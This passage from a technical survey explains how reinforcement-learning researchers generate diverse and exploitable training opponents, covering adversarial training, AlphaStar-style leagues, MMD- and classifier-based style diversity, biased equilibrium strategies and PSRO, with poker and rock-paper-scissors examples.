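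The generator can also limit how well the opponent optimizes. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) adds a reward for entropy, or randomness, to both players' objectives. A large entropy reward produces an opponent that acts almost at random, and gradually lowering the reward makes the opponent more rational. This suits tasks where random play is weak. It would fail in rock-paper-scissors, where the most random strategy is the equilibrium, because the learner would start against an opponent that every strategy does equally well against.

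*Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) restrains the opponent differently, by adding a term to its objective that adjusts during training so that the task gets progressively harder. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. The leader's gradient includes a term that accounts for this response, the kind of term that Hard-OSG leaves out. The method beat both robust and ordinary baselines, but it was tested on only two tasks.

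The most direct solution would be to reward the generator for the gap between a best response's return and the learner's, as regret-based methods do when choosing training tasks. An equilibrium opponent would then score zero. The difficulty is finding or estimating the best response to each candidate opponent.

### Adversaries without an adaptation step

Training against an adversary predates L2E. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and Gupta (2017) wanted controllers trained in simulation to still work when the real robot's weight or friction differed from the simulation's. They reasoned that such differences act like extra forces on the robot, so they trained a second agent to apply the most damaging forces it could.

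The two agents play a zero-sum game. If the controller follows policy $\mu$ and the adversary follows $\nu$, the average reward in state $s$ is

$$r_{\mu,\nu} = \mathbb{E}_{a^1 \sim \mu(\cdot \mid s),\; a^2 \sim \nu(\cdot \mid s)}\big[r(s, a^1, a^2)\big]$$

and the controller maximizes the discounted sum of these rewards while the adversary minimizes it. Pinto and colleagues tested the method on five tasks, including balancing a pendulum and making simulated bodies hop, walk and swim. They reported more stable training and better performance under changed conditions. The controllers also beat an ordinary baseline when no adversary was present.

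The adversary faces the controller without letting it adapt first. This produces a single policy that must cope with every disturbance, which is sensible for a robot that gets no practice games. It suits an exploiter less well, because L2E's objective counts only the reward the policy earns after adapting. An adversary trained without the adaptation step would often target weaknesses that a single update repairs, and might miss opponents to which the learner adapts badly.

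Training two agents against each other does not necessarily converge. The solution of the game is a saddle point, where neither side can improve alone, and *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* explains that this point is hard to find when both players are neural networks. In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026), adversaries falsify the sensor readings of a wind farm's controllers. The paper compares several training schemes and concludes that probably none of them will ever converge. The adversaries still exposed a weakness in an expert controller that did very well with clean readings. In four of the adversarial cases, it produced hardly more power than an unsteered wind farm.

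### AlphaStar's league

The StarCraft II program AlphaStar trained against a growing league of opponents instead of a single adversary. StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and see only part of the map. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) first trained a network to imitate human games. They then improved copies of it by reinforcement learning in three roles and regularly added frozen copies of these agents to the league.

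**Main agents** are the ones the developers want to make strong, and they never restart training. They play 35% of their games against current main agents and most of the rest against past members of the league, with more games against those that beat them.

**Main exploiters** play against the current main agents and look for weaknesses in them. A main exploiter enters the league when it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or when it reaches its time limit. It then resets to the imitation network and starts searching again.

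**League exploiters** are trained to find strategies that beat every member of the league. Each one joins the league when it beats every member in more than 70% of games or reaches a time limit, and it then has a 25% chance of being reset.

Each of these exploiters learns a strategy against its particular target and then serves as a training opponent. Despite its name, it does not adapt to whoever it meets. A main exploiter does much the same job as Hard-OSG, but its target does not adapt before the exploiter's reward is measured. The main exploiter may itself be easy to beat, which is acceptable because its purpose is to expose a weakness so that the main agent can correct it.

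Vinyals and colleagues also had to deal with targets that were too strong. An exploiter that loses nearly every game gets almost no useful reward. So when a main exploiter's chance of winning falls below 20%, it plays half of its games against earlier versions of the main agents, favoring those near its own level. This problem differs from the one at equilibrium because the strong main agent may have weaknesses worth finding, but the exploiter is not yet good enough to find them.

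The full league had three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters, and produced almost 900 players in 44 days. To measure what each role contributed, Vinyals and colleagues ran smaller experiments on one map with one of the game's three races.

| League | Elo rating of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
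| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Relative population performance compares whole populations, each using its best mixture of members. The 284-point Elo difference between the smallest and largest leagues corresponds to winning about 84% of games. This is strong evidence that adding exploiters helped, but weaker evidence about the particular roles, because the larger leagues also contained more learning agents and probably used more computation in total.

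A rating alone can mislead. In a separate comparison, pure self-play reached a rating of 1,519 against the test opponents, almost as high as the 1,540 of a mixture of self-play and games against past versions. But the self-play agent had forgotten how to beat some of its predecessors. Its lowest win rate against any past version of itself averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture.

### When exploiters stop finding weaknesses

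During AlphaStar's training, the main exploiters became less successful over time. Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main agents were becoming robust, and the main agents did improve against held-out opponents trained to follow particular human strategies. But an exploiter can also fail because it searches badly. Its reward measures how hard the main agents are for that exploiter to beat, and a better exploiter might still win.

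Huang, Wu and colleagues argued for this second explanation in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023). They point out that strong human players beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, an early attack with defensive buildings near the enemy's base. When they rebuilt AlphaStar's league, its exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent. The researchers suspect that an unrestricted search for strategies becomes too hard once the main agent is strong.

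Their method, ROA-Star, gives most exploiters a goal to narrow the search. Each goal is a strategy extracted from human games, including the first 20 buildings or units to produce, and the exploiter keeps it until its next restart. The exploiters come in two new forms:

- Exploitative exploiters start as copies of the current main agent and receive one of the goals with which that agent wins most often. They concentrate on carrying out this strategy better than the main agent does, for example by controlling their units more precisely.
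- Explorative exploiters start from the imitation network and receive a goal that the main agent carries out poorly. They look for strategies that the main agent has neglected.

At each restart, an exploiter has a 30% chance of becoming exploitative, a 50% chance of becoming explorative and a 20% chance of searching without a goal, as in AlphaStar.

Agents needed a separate training signal to follow unusual strategies. AlphaStar's reward for resembling a target build order allowed an agent to produce the common units and skip the crucial ones. ROA-Star rewards each correct item only until the first mistake, and adds a loss that pushes the agent towards the item it should have produced. On six rarely used build orders, agents with AlphaStar's reward never learned to produce the last item correctly. ROA-Star's explorative exploiters produced it correctly 50% to 80% of the time when they had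 completed all the earlier items.

Huang and colleagues scored each main agent, after five days of training, by its lowest win rate against any of the others. Their copy of AlphaStar scored 6%. It scored 12% with exploiters that pursued random goals and 21% with the two new kinds of exploiter. The complete method scored 50%, but it also trained agents to predict the opponent's hidden units and to scout for them. Adding only this training to AlphaStar raised its score to 19%, so better exploiters account for only part of the improvement.

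After ten days of training with the same computing resources as AlphaStar, ROA-Star's main agent won at least 44% of its games against every agent from both leagues, while AlphaStar's lowest win rate was 1%. This comparison covers only agents from the two leagues, and AlphaStar had far less computation here than in its original training. In a harder test, three professionals each played 20 games against the ROA-Star agent after 50 days of training and could study replays between games. The agent's win rate fell as they learned about it, and it won 10, 10 and 12 games against them.

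A new exploiter with enough training can still beat league-trained agents. *FightLadder* (2024), a benchmark built on fighting games, froze a league-trained agent and trained a PPO opponent against it until the opponent stopped improving, by which point it won 94% of games. League training made agents more robust than the baseline, but *Reinforcement Learning* notes that the new exploiter eventually beat agents from every method tested. A league whose exploiters no longer win may therefore still be far from equilibrium.

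### Why exploiters learn slowly from scratch

A new exploiter faces a strong opponent before it knows how to play. In a game that gives a reward only at the end, it may lose thousands of times without learning which of its actions came close to working. For example, in the StarCraft experiments of Vinyals and colleagues, an agent that learned without any human data reached an Elo rating of 149, below the 418 of the game's very easy built-in player. A network trained to imitate human players was rated 936 before any reinforcement learning.

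Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios*, describe the same problem in simulated football. An agent trained from scratch in each generation has to rediscover basic skills such as dribbling towards the goal. Letting it inherit the previous generation's weights saves a lot of time, but the resulting agents play in similar styles. The researchers let agents inherit weights early in training and used different reward functions to create variety, then later used a league in which the exploiter restarts every generation.

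Hard-OSG starts every opponent from random weights and gives it only 20 updates. That can work in Leduc poker, where a hand has few decisions and the networks are small. In StarCraft it would probably produce 300 opponents that can barely play. AlphaStar returns to a network that already imitates humans, which is a compromise between relearning everything and copying the last exploiter.

Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, speed up the search by using what the target already knows. A main agent trained with Q-learning has a function $Q_{\text{main}}(s, b)$ that estimates its own future reward from taking action $b$ in state $s$. In a zero-sum game, a position that the main agent considers bad for itself should be good for the exploiter. The exploiter's reward is

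$$r'_t = r_t - \alpha\gamma \max_b Q_{\text{main}}(s_{t+1}, b)$$

where $r_t$ is the game's ordinary reward and $\alpha$ now sets the weight of the main agent's opinion. The extra term applies only while the game is still going. The exploiter gets feedback after every move instead of waiting for the final result. The researchers also subtract a constant from the extra term so that it never rises above zero. Otherwise the exploiter could keep a favourable game going forever to collect more reward.

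The main agent's estimates are often wrong, particularly in the unfamiliar positions where an exploiter is meant to find weaknesses, so $\alpha$ was small, between 0.005 and 0.1 in the main tests. In a Connect 4 experiment against an opponent that looked only three moves ahead, an exploiter that relied entirely on the opponent's evaluation fell to an average result of about −0.75, where −1 means losing every game. The Minimax Exploiter combined the same evaluation with the real outcome and learned much faster than an agent trained only on the outcome.

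The method isn't always the best option. In an Atari boxing game, an agent trained with it learned faster than one rewarded only for winning, but more slowly than one rewarded for every punch that landed. Hitting the opponent is nearly always good in that game, so a simple hand-written reward was enough.

The largest test used *For Honor*, a commercial sword-fighting game. An exploiter was complete once it won 85% of its duels against the current main agent. In a run of about 100 hours, the league completed 16 Minimax Exploiters, compared with 13 when it used ordinary exploiters. In 24-hour runs, the method completed 11 exploiters with each of three random seeds, while exploiters with hand-written rewards for attacking or defending reached at most 9.

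The main agents differed more than these savings would suggest. The agent trained with Minimax Exploiters won 80% of 1,000 duels against the agent trained with ordinary exploiters, and 66% and 70% against the agents trained with attacking and defending exploiters. Bairamian and colleagues chose the best seed of each method for this comparison, so a lucky run could have had a large effect. The extra reward may have made the opponents more useful as well as more numerous, but the experiment doesn't test this separately.

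### League training in 2025 and 2026

More recent work applies league training outside games like StarCraft. *Learning to Contest* (2026) studies groups of six agents that share a resource, where a selfish newcomer may try to take everything. The agents have to learn when to contest its claims, because contesting wastes some of the resource. One group trained against a fixed adversary that always claims the resource, and another trained against a growing pool of learned exploiters. The researchers then trained a best response to each group to measure the group's exploitability, on a scale where a group with no protection scores 6.

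Agents trained against the pool scored between 1.20 and 1.51, depending on how wasteful a contest was. Those trained against the fixed adversary scored between 1.90 and 2.24. The fixed adversary makes the same claim every time, so agents have no reason to learn when contesting is worthwhile. The experiment compares learned exploiters with a scripted opponent fairly cleanly, but it does not separate the effect of using learned exploiters from the effect of the growing pool's greater variety.

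*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) used a league to train drones that race at up to 22 metres per second. Each agent trains against its own past versions and a fixed pool of drones trained in other ways, some of which ignore their competitors. The league contains no exploiters. In 64,000 simulated four-drone races, agents trained only against their past versions completed about 80% of the course on average. The league agents completed more of the course and had an average lap time of 4.96 seconds, compared with 5.06 seconds for the agents trained only against their past versions.

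Drones that had trained only with each other did much worse with unfamiliar partners. Together, they avoided one another almost perfectly by settling into complementary racing lines, but when each raced against copies of itself, average completion dropped to about 60%. In the same test with four drones, the league agents reached about 90%, as did agents trained against their past selves. The league agents kept an advantage with more drones than in training, though their completion rate fell to 56% with eight.

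The test races included opponents trained with the same methods as those in the league's fixed pool, so some of the league's advantage may come from familiarity. Still, Geles and colleagues got this improvement by adding opponents that behaved differently, without training any of them to be harder to beat.

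## Making opponents differ in style

Hard-OSG doesn't make opponents differ from each other, so they could all end up beating the learner in the same way. L2E adds a second procedure, diverse opponent strategy generation (Diverse-OSG), which rewards each new opponent for playing differently from the others in its group. This reward requires a numerical measure of how different two styles are, and the opponents will differ only in ways that affect that measure.

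### Style as a pair of statistics

Poker players usually describe style along two axes. As Murgoci and colleagues explain, players are tight or loose depending on how often they enter a hand, and passive or aggressive depending on how often they raise instead of calling. A calling station is loose and passive, calling almost everything, while a maniac raises with almost any cards. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses two such statistics. The first, VPIP, is the share of hands in which a player voluntarily puts chips into the pot before the first public cards appear. The second is the share in which the player raises at that stage.

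Such statistics separate players well but leave out much of what decides a game. In *Poker Arena* (2026), language models had VPIPs between 14.8% and 32.0% and made between 0.69 and 3.34 bets or raises per call, yet neither number alone predicted who won the most chips. In *Game Arena* (2026), the most and least profitable models had similar VPIPs of 96.4% and 89.6%, but their results differed by more than 140 big blinds per 100 hands. Much of that difference probably came from decisions later in the hand. A generator that only varied these statistics might produce opponents that all make the same mistakes after the first round of betting.

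### Diverse-OSG step by step

Diverse-OSG compares whole games instead. It starts with the opponent that Hard-OSG has just built and adds up to four more, one at a time. Each new opponent starts from random weights and receives 50 updates, which work as follows:

1. The new opponent plays against the base policy.
2. The program writes each game as one long vector containing the states and the opponent's actions in order.
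3. It compares eight of these vectors with those from each earlier opponent in the group, and finds the most similar one.
4. A gradient step raises the new opponent's reward plus 0.8 times its distance from that most similar opponent.

The distance is the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistical measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Here each distribution is over the games that one opponent produces. Wu and colleagues first define the similarity of two games $\tau$ and $\tau'$ with a Gaussian kernel:

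$$k(\tau, \tau') = \exp\left(-\frac{\|g(\tau) - g(\tau')\|^2}{2h}\right)$$

The function $g$ turns a game into its vector, and the bandwidth $h$, which they set to 1, controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. Identical games have a similarity of 1, and very different games have a similarity near 0. For opponents $i$ and $j$,

$$\text{MMD}^2(i, j) = \mathbb{E}\,k(\tau_i, \tau_i') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(\tau_i, \tau_j) + \mathbb{E}\,k(\tau_j, \tau_j')$$

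The first and last terms are the average similarity between two games of the same opponent, and the middle term uses one game from each. The result is zero only if both opponents produce the same distribution of games. The new opponent $j$, with weights $\phi_j$, then minimizes

$$L(\phi_j) = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] - 0.8 \min_{i < j} \text{MMD}^2(i, j)$$

where $r_t$ is the opponent's own reward. Taking the minimum prevents the new opponent from copying one member of the group while staying far from the others.

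This comparison covers only the current group, so a new opponent can resemble one from an earlier iteration. L2E's pool grows by up to five opponents in each of about 300 iterations. The reward also comes from games against the base policy before it adapts. Only the first opponent in each group has trained against an adapted learner, so the others may be easy to exploit once the learner adapts using a few of their games.

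In *Diversity-Inducing Policy Gradient*, Masood and Doshi-Velez (2019) had used almost the same objective, with the same bandwidth and the same comparison to the nearest earlier policy. They wanted several good solutions to one task, such as treating a patient with many small doses or a single large one, and argued that diversity is only meaningful among policies that solve the task well. That makes sense for a doctor choosing a treatment, but an exploiter also benefits from practising against opponents that play badly in different ways.

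Wu and colleagues checked their method by plotting how often the generated Leduc opponents call, raise or fold with each private card. Opponents generated without the MMD term have similar action frequencies, while those generated with it cover a wide range of cards and actions. The plots cover only the first betting round and don't show whether the learner has to respond differently to each opponent.

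### The distance soon stops growing

The MMD term rewards opponents for differing in even one action. Suppose two opponents play deterministically and always receive the same cards. The program writes each action as a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the chosen action and a 0 for each of the others. If the opponents differ in a single action and the recorded states stay the same, two entries differ by 1 each. The squared distance between their games is then 2, and the similarity is $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. Each opponent's own games are identical and so have a similarity of 1, which makes the squared MMD 1 − 2 × 0.37 + 1, or about 1.26.

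With $n$ changed actions, the same calculation gives $2(1 - e^{-n/h})$, which can never exceed 2.

| Changed actions | Squared MMD, bandwidth 1 | Squared MMD, bandwidth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 1.99 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 1.26 |

With L2E's bandwidth of 1, changing one action earns a new opponent 63% of the maximum diversity bonus. Weighted by 0.8, this is worth about as much to the opponent as winning one more chip per game. Changing a sixth action adds the equivalent of less than 0.01 chips. The bonus therefore strongly encourages the opponent to differ from its nearest neighbour, but gives it almost no reason to choose a large difference over a small one.

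Saturation can happen even sooner in poker because the vectors also contain the states. If the input records the pot in chips, a raise that makes the pot two chips larger at the next decision adds 4 to the squared distance. With the changed action included, the squared MMD is already 1.90. Wu and colleagues report that a bandwidth of 1 gave satisfactory results. A larger bandwidth would keep rewarding bigger differences but give less incentive to make the first one.

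Saturation also helps by limiting how much reward an opponent can collect for behaving strangely at the expense of playing well. *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (2026) shows this tradeoff in a combat game, where increasing the reward for fighting at close range lowered the agent's win rate from nearly 100% to as low as 40%.

Random cards make the distance harder to estimate. Suppose an opponent receives one of three private cards with equal probability, always plays a given card the same way, and produces completely dissimilar games with different cards. Two of its games then match only a third of the time, so the squared MMD between two such opponents is at most 0.67. With eight games from each opponent, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.17 even if their strategies are identical. The new opponent's updates therefore depend partly on which cards the two players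 happened to receive.

### Why the MMD term favours one-sided opponents

The distance also grows when an opponent's own games resemble each other, so it rewards predictable play as well as unusual play. This predictability probably helps an exploiter.

Rock-paper-scissors shows this clearly. Suppose the base policy plays every move with equal probability, and Hard-OSG has produced an opponent that does the same. Any new opponent earns zero on average against the base policy, so only the style term matters. For a single round, the squared MMD between opponents with move probabilities $p$ and $q$ is

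$$(1 - e^{-1}) \sum_a (p_a - q_a)^2$$

The strategies furthest from uniform play are always rock, always paper and always scissors, each at a squared distance of 0.42. Three well-optimized new opponents would therefore become these three players. The learner can't exploit the first opponent in the group, but it can win a full point per round against each of the next three, using a different response for each.

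In this example, diversity solves the problem that an exploiter has nothing left to learn from the opponents that are hardest to exploit. It works so well because the game has only one decision, and changing an opponent's favourite move always changes the best response. Most decisions in poker matter less than this one.

### Opponents that a classifier can tell apart

Jing and colleagues measure style by whether a classifier can recognise the opponent. Their framework, OEOM (Open-Ended Opponent Modeling), trains six opponent policies at a time. A classifier $q$ uses an opponent's observations and actions so far to estimate which of the six is playing. Each opponent earns extra reward when its actions make it easier to recognise.

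More formally, OEOM tries to maximise the mutual information $I(\tau; K)$ between a game $\tau$ and the opponent's number $K$. Mutual information measures how much seeing the game reduces uncertainty about who played it. Calculating it exactly would mean considering every possible game, so Jing and colleagues maximise a lower bound instead:

$$I(\tau; K) \geq J_{\text{style}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \big(\log q(k \mid h_t) - \log q(k \mid h_{t-1})\big)\right]$$

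Here $h_t$ is the opponent's history of observations and actions up to time $t$, and $k$ is the opponent's number. If an action raises the classifier's probability for the right opponent from one sixth to one half, the opponent immediately earns $\log 3$, or about 1.10. The opponent is therefore rewarded for the specific actions that made it recognisable.

Almost everything in the sum cancels, because each step subtracts what the previous step added. Jing and colleagues set the starting probability to 1, which leaves only $\log q(k \mid h_{T-1})$, the logarithm of the classifier's final probability for the right opponent. Its average cannot exceed $-H(K \mid \tau)$, the negative of the uncertainty about the opponent that remains after seeing the game. The mutual information is $H(K) - H(K \mid \tau)$, and the initial uncertainty $H(K)$ is never negative, so the bound holds.

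Even when the classifier's probabilities are perfectly accurate, the bound is lower than the mutual information by $H(K)$. Jing and colleagues also state that the two are equal in this case, but their proof drops that term. For six equally likely opponents, $H(K)$ is $\log 6$, or about 1.79, so if the classifier always identifies the right opponent, the bound is 0 while the mutual information is 1.79. The missing term is constant, so it does not change which opponents score best.

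OEOM adds this style reward to the ordinary reward from playing against other members of the population. It also regularly replaces the weakest opponent with a copy of the strongest. The two are indistinguishable at first, so the style reward pushes them to play differently. The opponents never play the learner while they train, so they can train any kind of learner but don't target a particular learner's weaknesses.

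This reward has a maximum too. Once the classifier recognises all six opponents, making them more different doesn't increase the reward. A small habit may be enough for the classifier to recognise an opponent, such as circling to the left before an attack in a chasing game. The classifier also compares only the current six, so an opponent can still resemble one from an earlier generation.

### Biasing an equilibrium strategy

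A designer who already knows which styles matter can build them directly. Caen and colleagues created StratFormer's opponents by starting with an equilibrium strategy for Leduc poker and pushing it in a chosen direction. Where the equilibrium mixes several actions, they convert each action's probability to log-odds $\ell_a$ and compute

$$\ell'_a = \ell_a + w f(a) + \eta_a$$

The function $f$ describes the style by giving each action a positive or negative bias. The weight $w$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of this bias, and $\eta_a$ is random noise that makes opponents of the same type slightly different. Converting back from the logarithmic scale gives the new probabilities. For example, if the equilibrium splits evenly between calling and raising, adding 1 to the log-odds of raising increases its probability from 50% to 73%.

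Caen and colleagues defined six archetypes and tested each at two strengths. The table gives each opponent's exploitability in big blinds per hand.

| Archetype | Behaviour | Exploitability at $w$ = 0.35 | Exploitability at $w$ = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | Rarely raises | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Over-caller | Calls too much | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Loose-aggressive | Plays and raises many hands | 0.25 | 0.60 |
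| Tight-passive | Plays few hands and mostly calls | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Nit | Folds too much | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Maniac | Raises too much | 0.46 | 1.26 |

The same weight produces very different exploitabilities, so changing an opponent's style also changes how much an exploiter can win. To cover the range of exploitability evenly in training, Caen and colleagues generated many candidate opponents with random weights, sorted them by exploitability and chose 50 at regular intervals.

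This method makes it easy to understand what each opponent does wrong, but it leaves out some obvious mistakes. Caen and colleagues leave the strategy unchanged wherever the equilibrium always takes the same action, so their nits can't fold a hand that the equilibrium never folds, although a nervous beginner might. StratFormer was tested on new opponents, but the same method generated both these and the training opponents. The results therefore show how well it handles new versions of familiar kinds of mistakes, and give less evidence about unfamiliar kinds.

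Murgoci and colleagues write tables of action probabilities for each archetype, so they don't need an equilibrium. These tables can contain any mistake, including folding whenever possible.

| Method | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse-OSG | Games against the base policy | Differences beyond the first few actions |
| OEOM | A population trained together and a classifier | Differences beyond those that identify each opponent |
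| StratFormer | An equilibrium strategy and a list of biases | Mistakes where the equilibrium always takes one action |
| Hand-written tables | Expert knowledge of the game | Styles the expert did not consider |

### Comparing decisions in the same situation

Wu and colleagues observe that players with different styles differ most in what they do in the same state. They measure the distance between games, which captures this only indirectly, because games also differ in their cards and because a single different action early on leads to different later states. Several other measures compare decisions more directly.

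*Graph-SND* (2026) describes System Neural Diversity, which averages the distance between two policies' action probabilities when both receive the same observations. In Leduc poker, a program could compute this distance for all 936 information sets, which would remove the noise from random cards. Each information set would then need a weight, because a difference in one that never arises has no effect on play.

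*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) applies this approach in full to a seven-round game with two actions, recording how often each strategy cooperated after every possible history of the other players' actions. This gave 5,461 numbers per strategy and is only feasible in very small games. For larger ones, Lin (2025), in *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, groups similar states so that a program can compare players who never reach exactly the same position. The measure depends on both how much the players' situations overlap and how similarly they act in them.

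The size of an action can also matter. *RevengeBench* (2026) treats directions of movement as either the same or different, but gives partial credit for a poker raise that is close to the right size. L2E's one-hot actions work in Leduc poker because the rules fix the size of every raise. In a game where players choose how much to bet, one-hot actions would either leave out the amount or treat raises of 50 and 51 chips as completely different.

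Even a careful measure of style can partly reflect something else. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) compares the distribution of a chess champion's moves with that of a program that imitates the champion. The paper warns that some of the measured similarity may come from the way the method searches for moves and compresses the data.

### Describing a style in words

Language models can generate styles without requiring a chosen distance between actions. *SAGE* (2026) creates Leduc opponents by instructing a language model to play a role. The nit, for example, is told to play only kings and never bluff. Each opponent is defined by one paragraph of text, but every decision requires a call to the model.

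*Program Distillation* (2026) has a language model write programs that play Pong in a requested style, using feedback on both score and style. The programs followed a cautious, steady style more consistently than any other, and those that followed it most closely were also the strongest players. A generator that rewards both winning and style may therefore have trouble preserving styles that lose more often, even though they are useful for training an exploiter.

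*PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu et al., 2026) generates training partners for cooperative games. A language model writes many descriptions of behaviour, and the method measures how much they differ by comparing their text embeddings. The same model then turns each description into a program and judges from test games whether the program behaves as described, while a second model suggests improvements.

The researchers trained an agent with these partners and tested it with scripted partners it had not trained with. In a cooking game, its average score with the partner it handled worst was 31.2, compared with 11.2 for the best of four other methods. But the standard deviation across five runs was 44.6, so the advantage was very unreliable. In a simpler meeting task, the corresponding scores were 1.41 and 1.40.

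Teiletche and colleagues argue that measures based on games can count the same strategy twice, for example when two cooks who only carry onions walk different routes through the kitchen. The paper's own measure reduces this problem, but two different descriptions can still call for the same response.

### Different behaviour, same counter-strategy

An exploiter learns most from a new style if it requires a new counter-strategy. All the methods above assume that opponents who behave differently will usually require one. The assumption can fail in both directions, even in rock-paper-scissors:

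| Opponents | Move probabilities (rock, paper, scissors) | Squared MMD | Best responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | (1, 0, 0) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.34 | Paper for both |
| B and C | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) | 0.013 | Paper, then scissors |

Always playing paper is the best response to both opponents in the first pair, even though they are 27 times further apart than those in the second. The opponents in the second pair look nearly identical, but an exploiter that keeps playing paper against C scores 0 points per round, whereas scissors would score 0.1.

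In poker, a single action can matter much more. Suppose a learner holds a jack in the second round of Leduc poker, the public card is a king and the opponent has a queen. Each player has put 3 chips into the pot. If both players check, the learner loses 3 chips. If the learner bluffs by betting 4 chips, it wins 3 when the opponent folds and loses 7 when the opponent calls. Bluffing is therefore 6 chips better than checking against an opponent who always folds here, and 4 chips worse against one who always calls. The simple calculation above would count the opponent's change from folding to calling the same as a change that didn't affect the result.

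StratFormer had trouble with a distinction of this kind. Against the milder over-caller, it earned 0.171 big blinds per hand less than the equilibrium strategy would have. Caen and colleagues suspect that it bluffed too much against a player who rarely folds. The training opponents came from the same method, so training against the right styles does not guarantee that a learner will find the counter-strategy to each.

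*Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (Rahman, Fosong and colleagues, 2022) tested for this problem directly in cooperative games. The paper calls differences between teammates superficial when the same best response works for both. In one task, two agents had to meet in a corner of a small grid. One earlier diversity method produced several teammates that took different routes to the same corner, so a learner trained with them did not need to learn to meet anyone in the other corners.

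Rahman and colleagues compared several ways of generating teammates. One maximised the differences between whole games, as Diverse-OSG does, and another rewarded teammates that a classifier could tell apart, as OEOM does. Their own method, BRDiv, trained teammates so that the best response to each one worked badly with the others. Learners trained with BRDiv's teammates did best overall in the grid task and in a food-gathering task. Across the methods, the BRDiv score of a set of teammates correlated with the learner's performance at 0.77 in the first task and 0.80 in the second.

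The older methods sometimes found equally useful teammates, but their results varied more from run to run. Teammates that need different responses usually behave differently too, so maximising differences in behaviour is a reasonable but unreliable way to get different counter-strategies.

BRDiv lost its advantage when the learner met teammates who played badly, especially in a cooking task where some could do only part of the job. BRDiv selects for teammates that do well with their own best response, so it rarely produces incompetent ones. This matters for exploiters because they earn most of their reward from opponents who make mistakes, so they need variety in those mistakes as well as in good play. Payoff-based measures of diversity can avoid superficial differences, but they still depend on which strategies the generator searches.

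## Growing a population of opponents from best responses

One widely used way to generate new opponents is to train a best response to the existing population, add it to the population and repeat. Lanctot and colleagues introduced this method in 2017 as policy-space response oracles (PSRO), where an oracle is any procedure that finds a best response. PSRO is designed to approximate a Nash equilibrium, and a population that achieves this perfectly can still be a poor training set for teaching an exploiter to adapt.

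### How PSRO works

PSRO starts with a single policy, such as one that acts at random, and repeats four steps:

1. Play the policies in the population against each other and record their average payoffs in a table.
2. Treat the table as a small game, in which each player's only move is to choose a policy, and solve it. The solution is a mixture that gives each policy a probability.
3. Use reinforcement learning to train a new policy against this mixture, drawing one opponent from it for each game.
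4. Add the new policy to the population.

Lanctot and colleagues point out that several older methods follow the same loop with a different mixture in step 2. Giving all the weight to the newest policy is iterated best response, which cycles forever in rock-paper-scissors. Fictitious play weights all the policies equally, which escapes the cycle but wastes effort finding policies that are already in the population. For example, if the population contains rock and paper, the best response to an equal mixture is paper.

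Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, measure progress by population exploitability, the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the population can reach. In a symmetric zero-sum game, where both players have the same options and the value is 0, it is

$$PE(\Pi) = \min_{\sigma \in \Delta(\Pi)} \; \max_{\pi} \; U(\pi, \sigma)$$

Here $\Delta(\Pi)$ is the set of all mixtures of the policies in population $\Pi$, and $U(\pi, \sigma)$ is what policy $\pi$ earns against mixture $\sigma$. The maximum ranges over every policy in the game, including those outside the population.

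Suppose PSRO starts with a player who always chooses rock. Paper wins a point per round against it, so the population exploitability is 1, and PSRO adds paper. A mixture that plays rock with probability $r$ and paper otherwise loses $r$ points per round to paper and $1 - 2r$ to scissors. The larger loss is smallest when $r$ is 1/3, where both losses are 1/3, so population exploitability is now 1/3. After PSRO adds scissors, a mixture can match the equilibrium, and population exploitability falls to 0.

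| Population | Solution of the small game | Exploitability of that solution | Population exploitability | Next addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Rock | 1 | 1 | Paper |
| Rock, paper | Paper | 1 | 1/3 | Scissors |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 1/3 each | 0 | 0 | None |

The solution of the small game doesn't reflect the progress in the second row. Paper beats rock, so the solution puts all its weight on paper and loses a full point to scissors. A variant called Anytime PSRO instead looks for the least exploitable mixture, which here is one third rock and two thirds paper. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Simulation-Free PSRO* that Anytime PSRO trains the best response and adjusts the mixture at the same time, using the results of the training games.

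### A complete population can be a poor training set

Three players who each repeat a single move have a population exploitability of 0, but an exploiter would learn little from them. It could identify each player after one round, then win every later round by playing whatever beats the opponent's last move.

This rule works badly against an opponent who only favours rock, playing it half the time and each other move a quarter of the time. It earns 0.0625 points per round, a quarter of what always playing paper would earn. To do better, the exploiter has to learn to count moves over many rounds, which it can practise only against opponents with partial weaknesses. Nothing in PSRO favours adding such opponents, because every strategy in the game is already a mixture of the three in its population.

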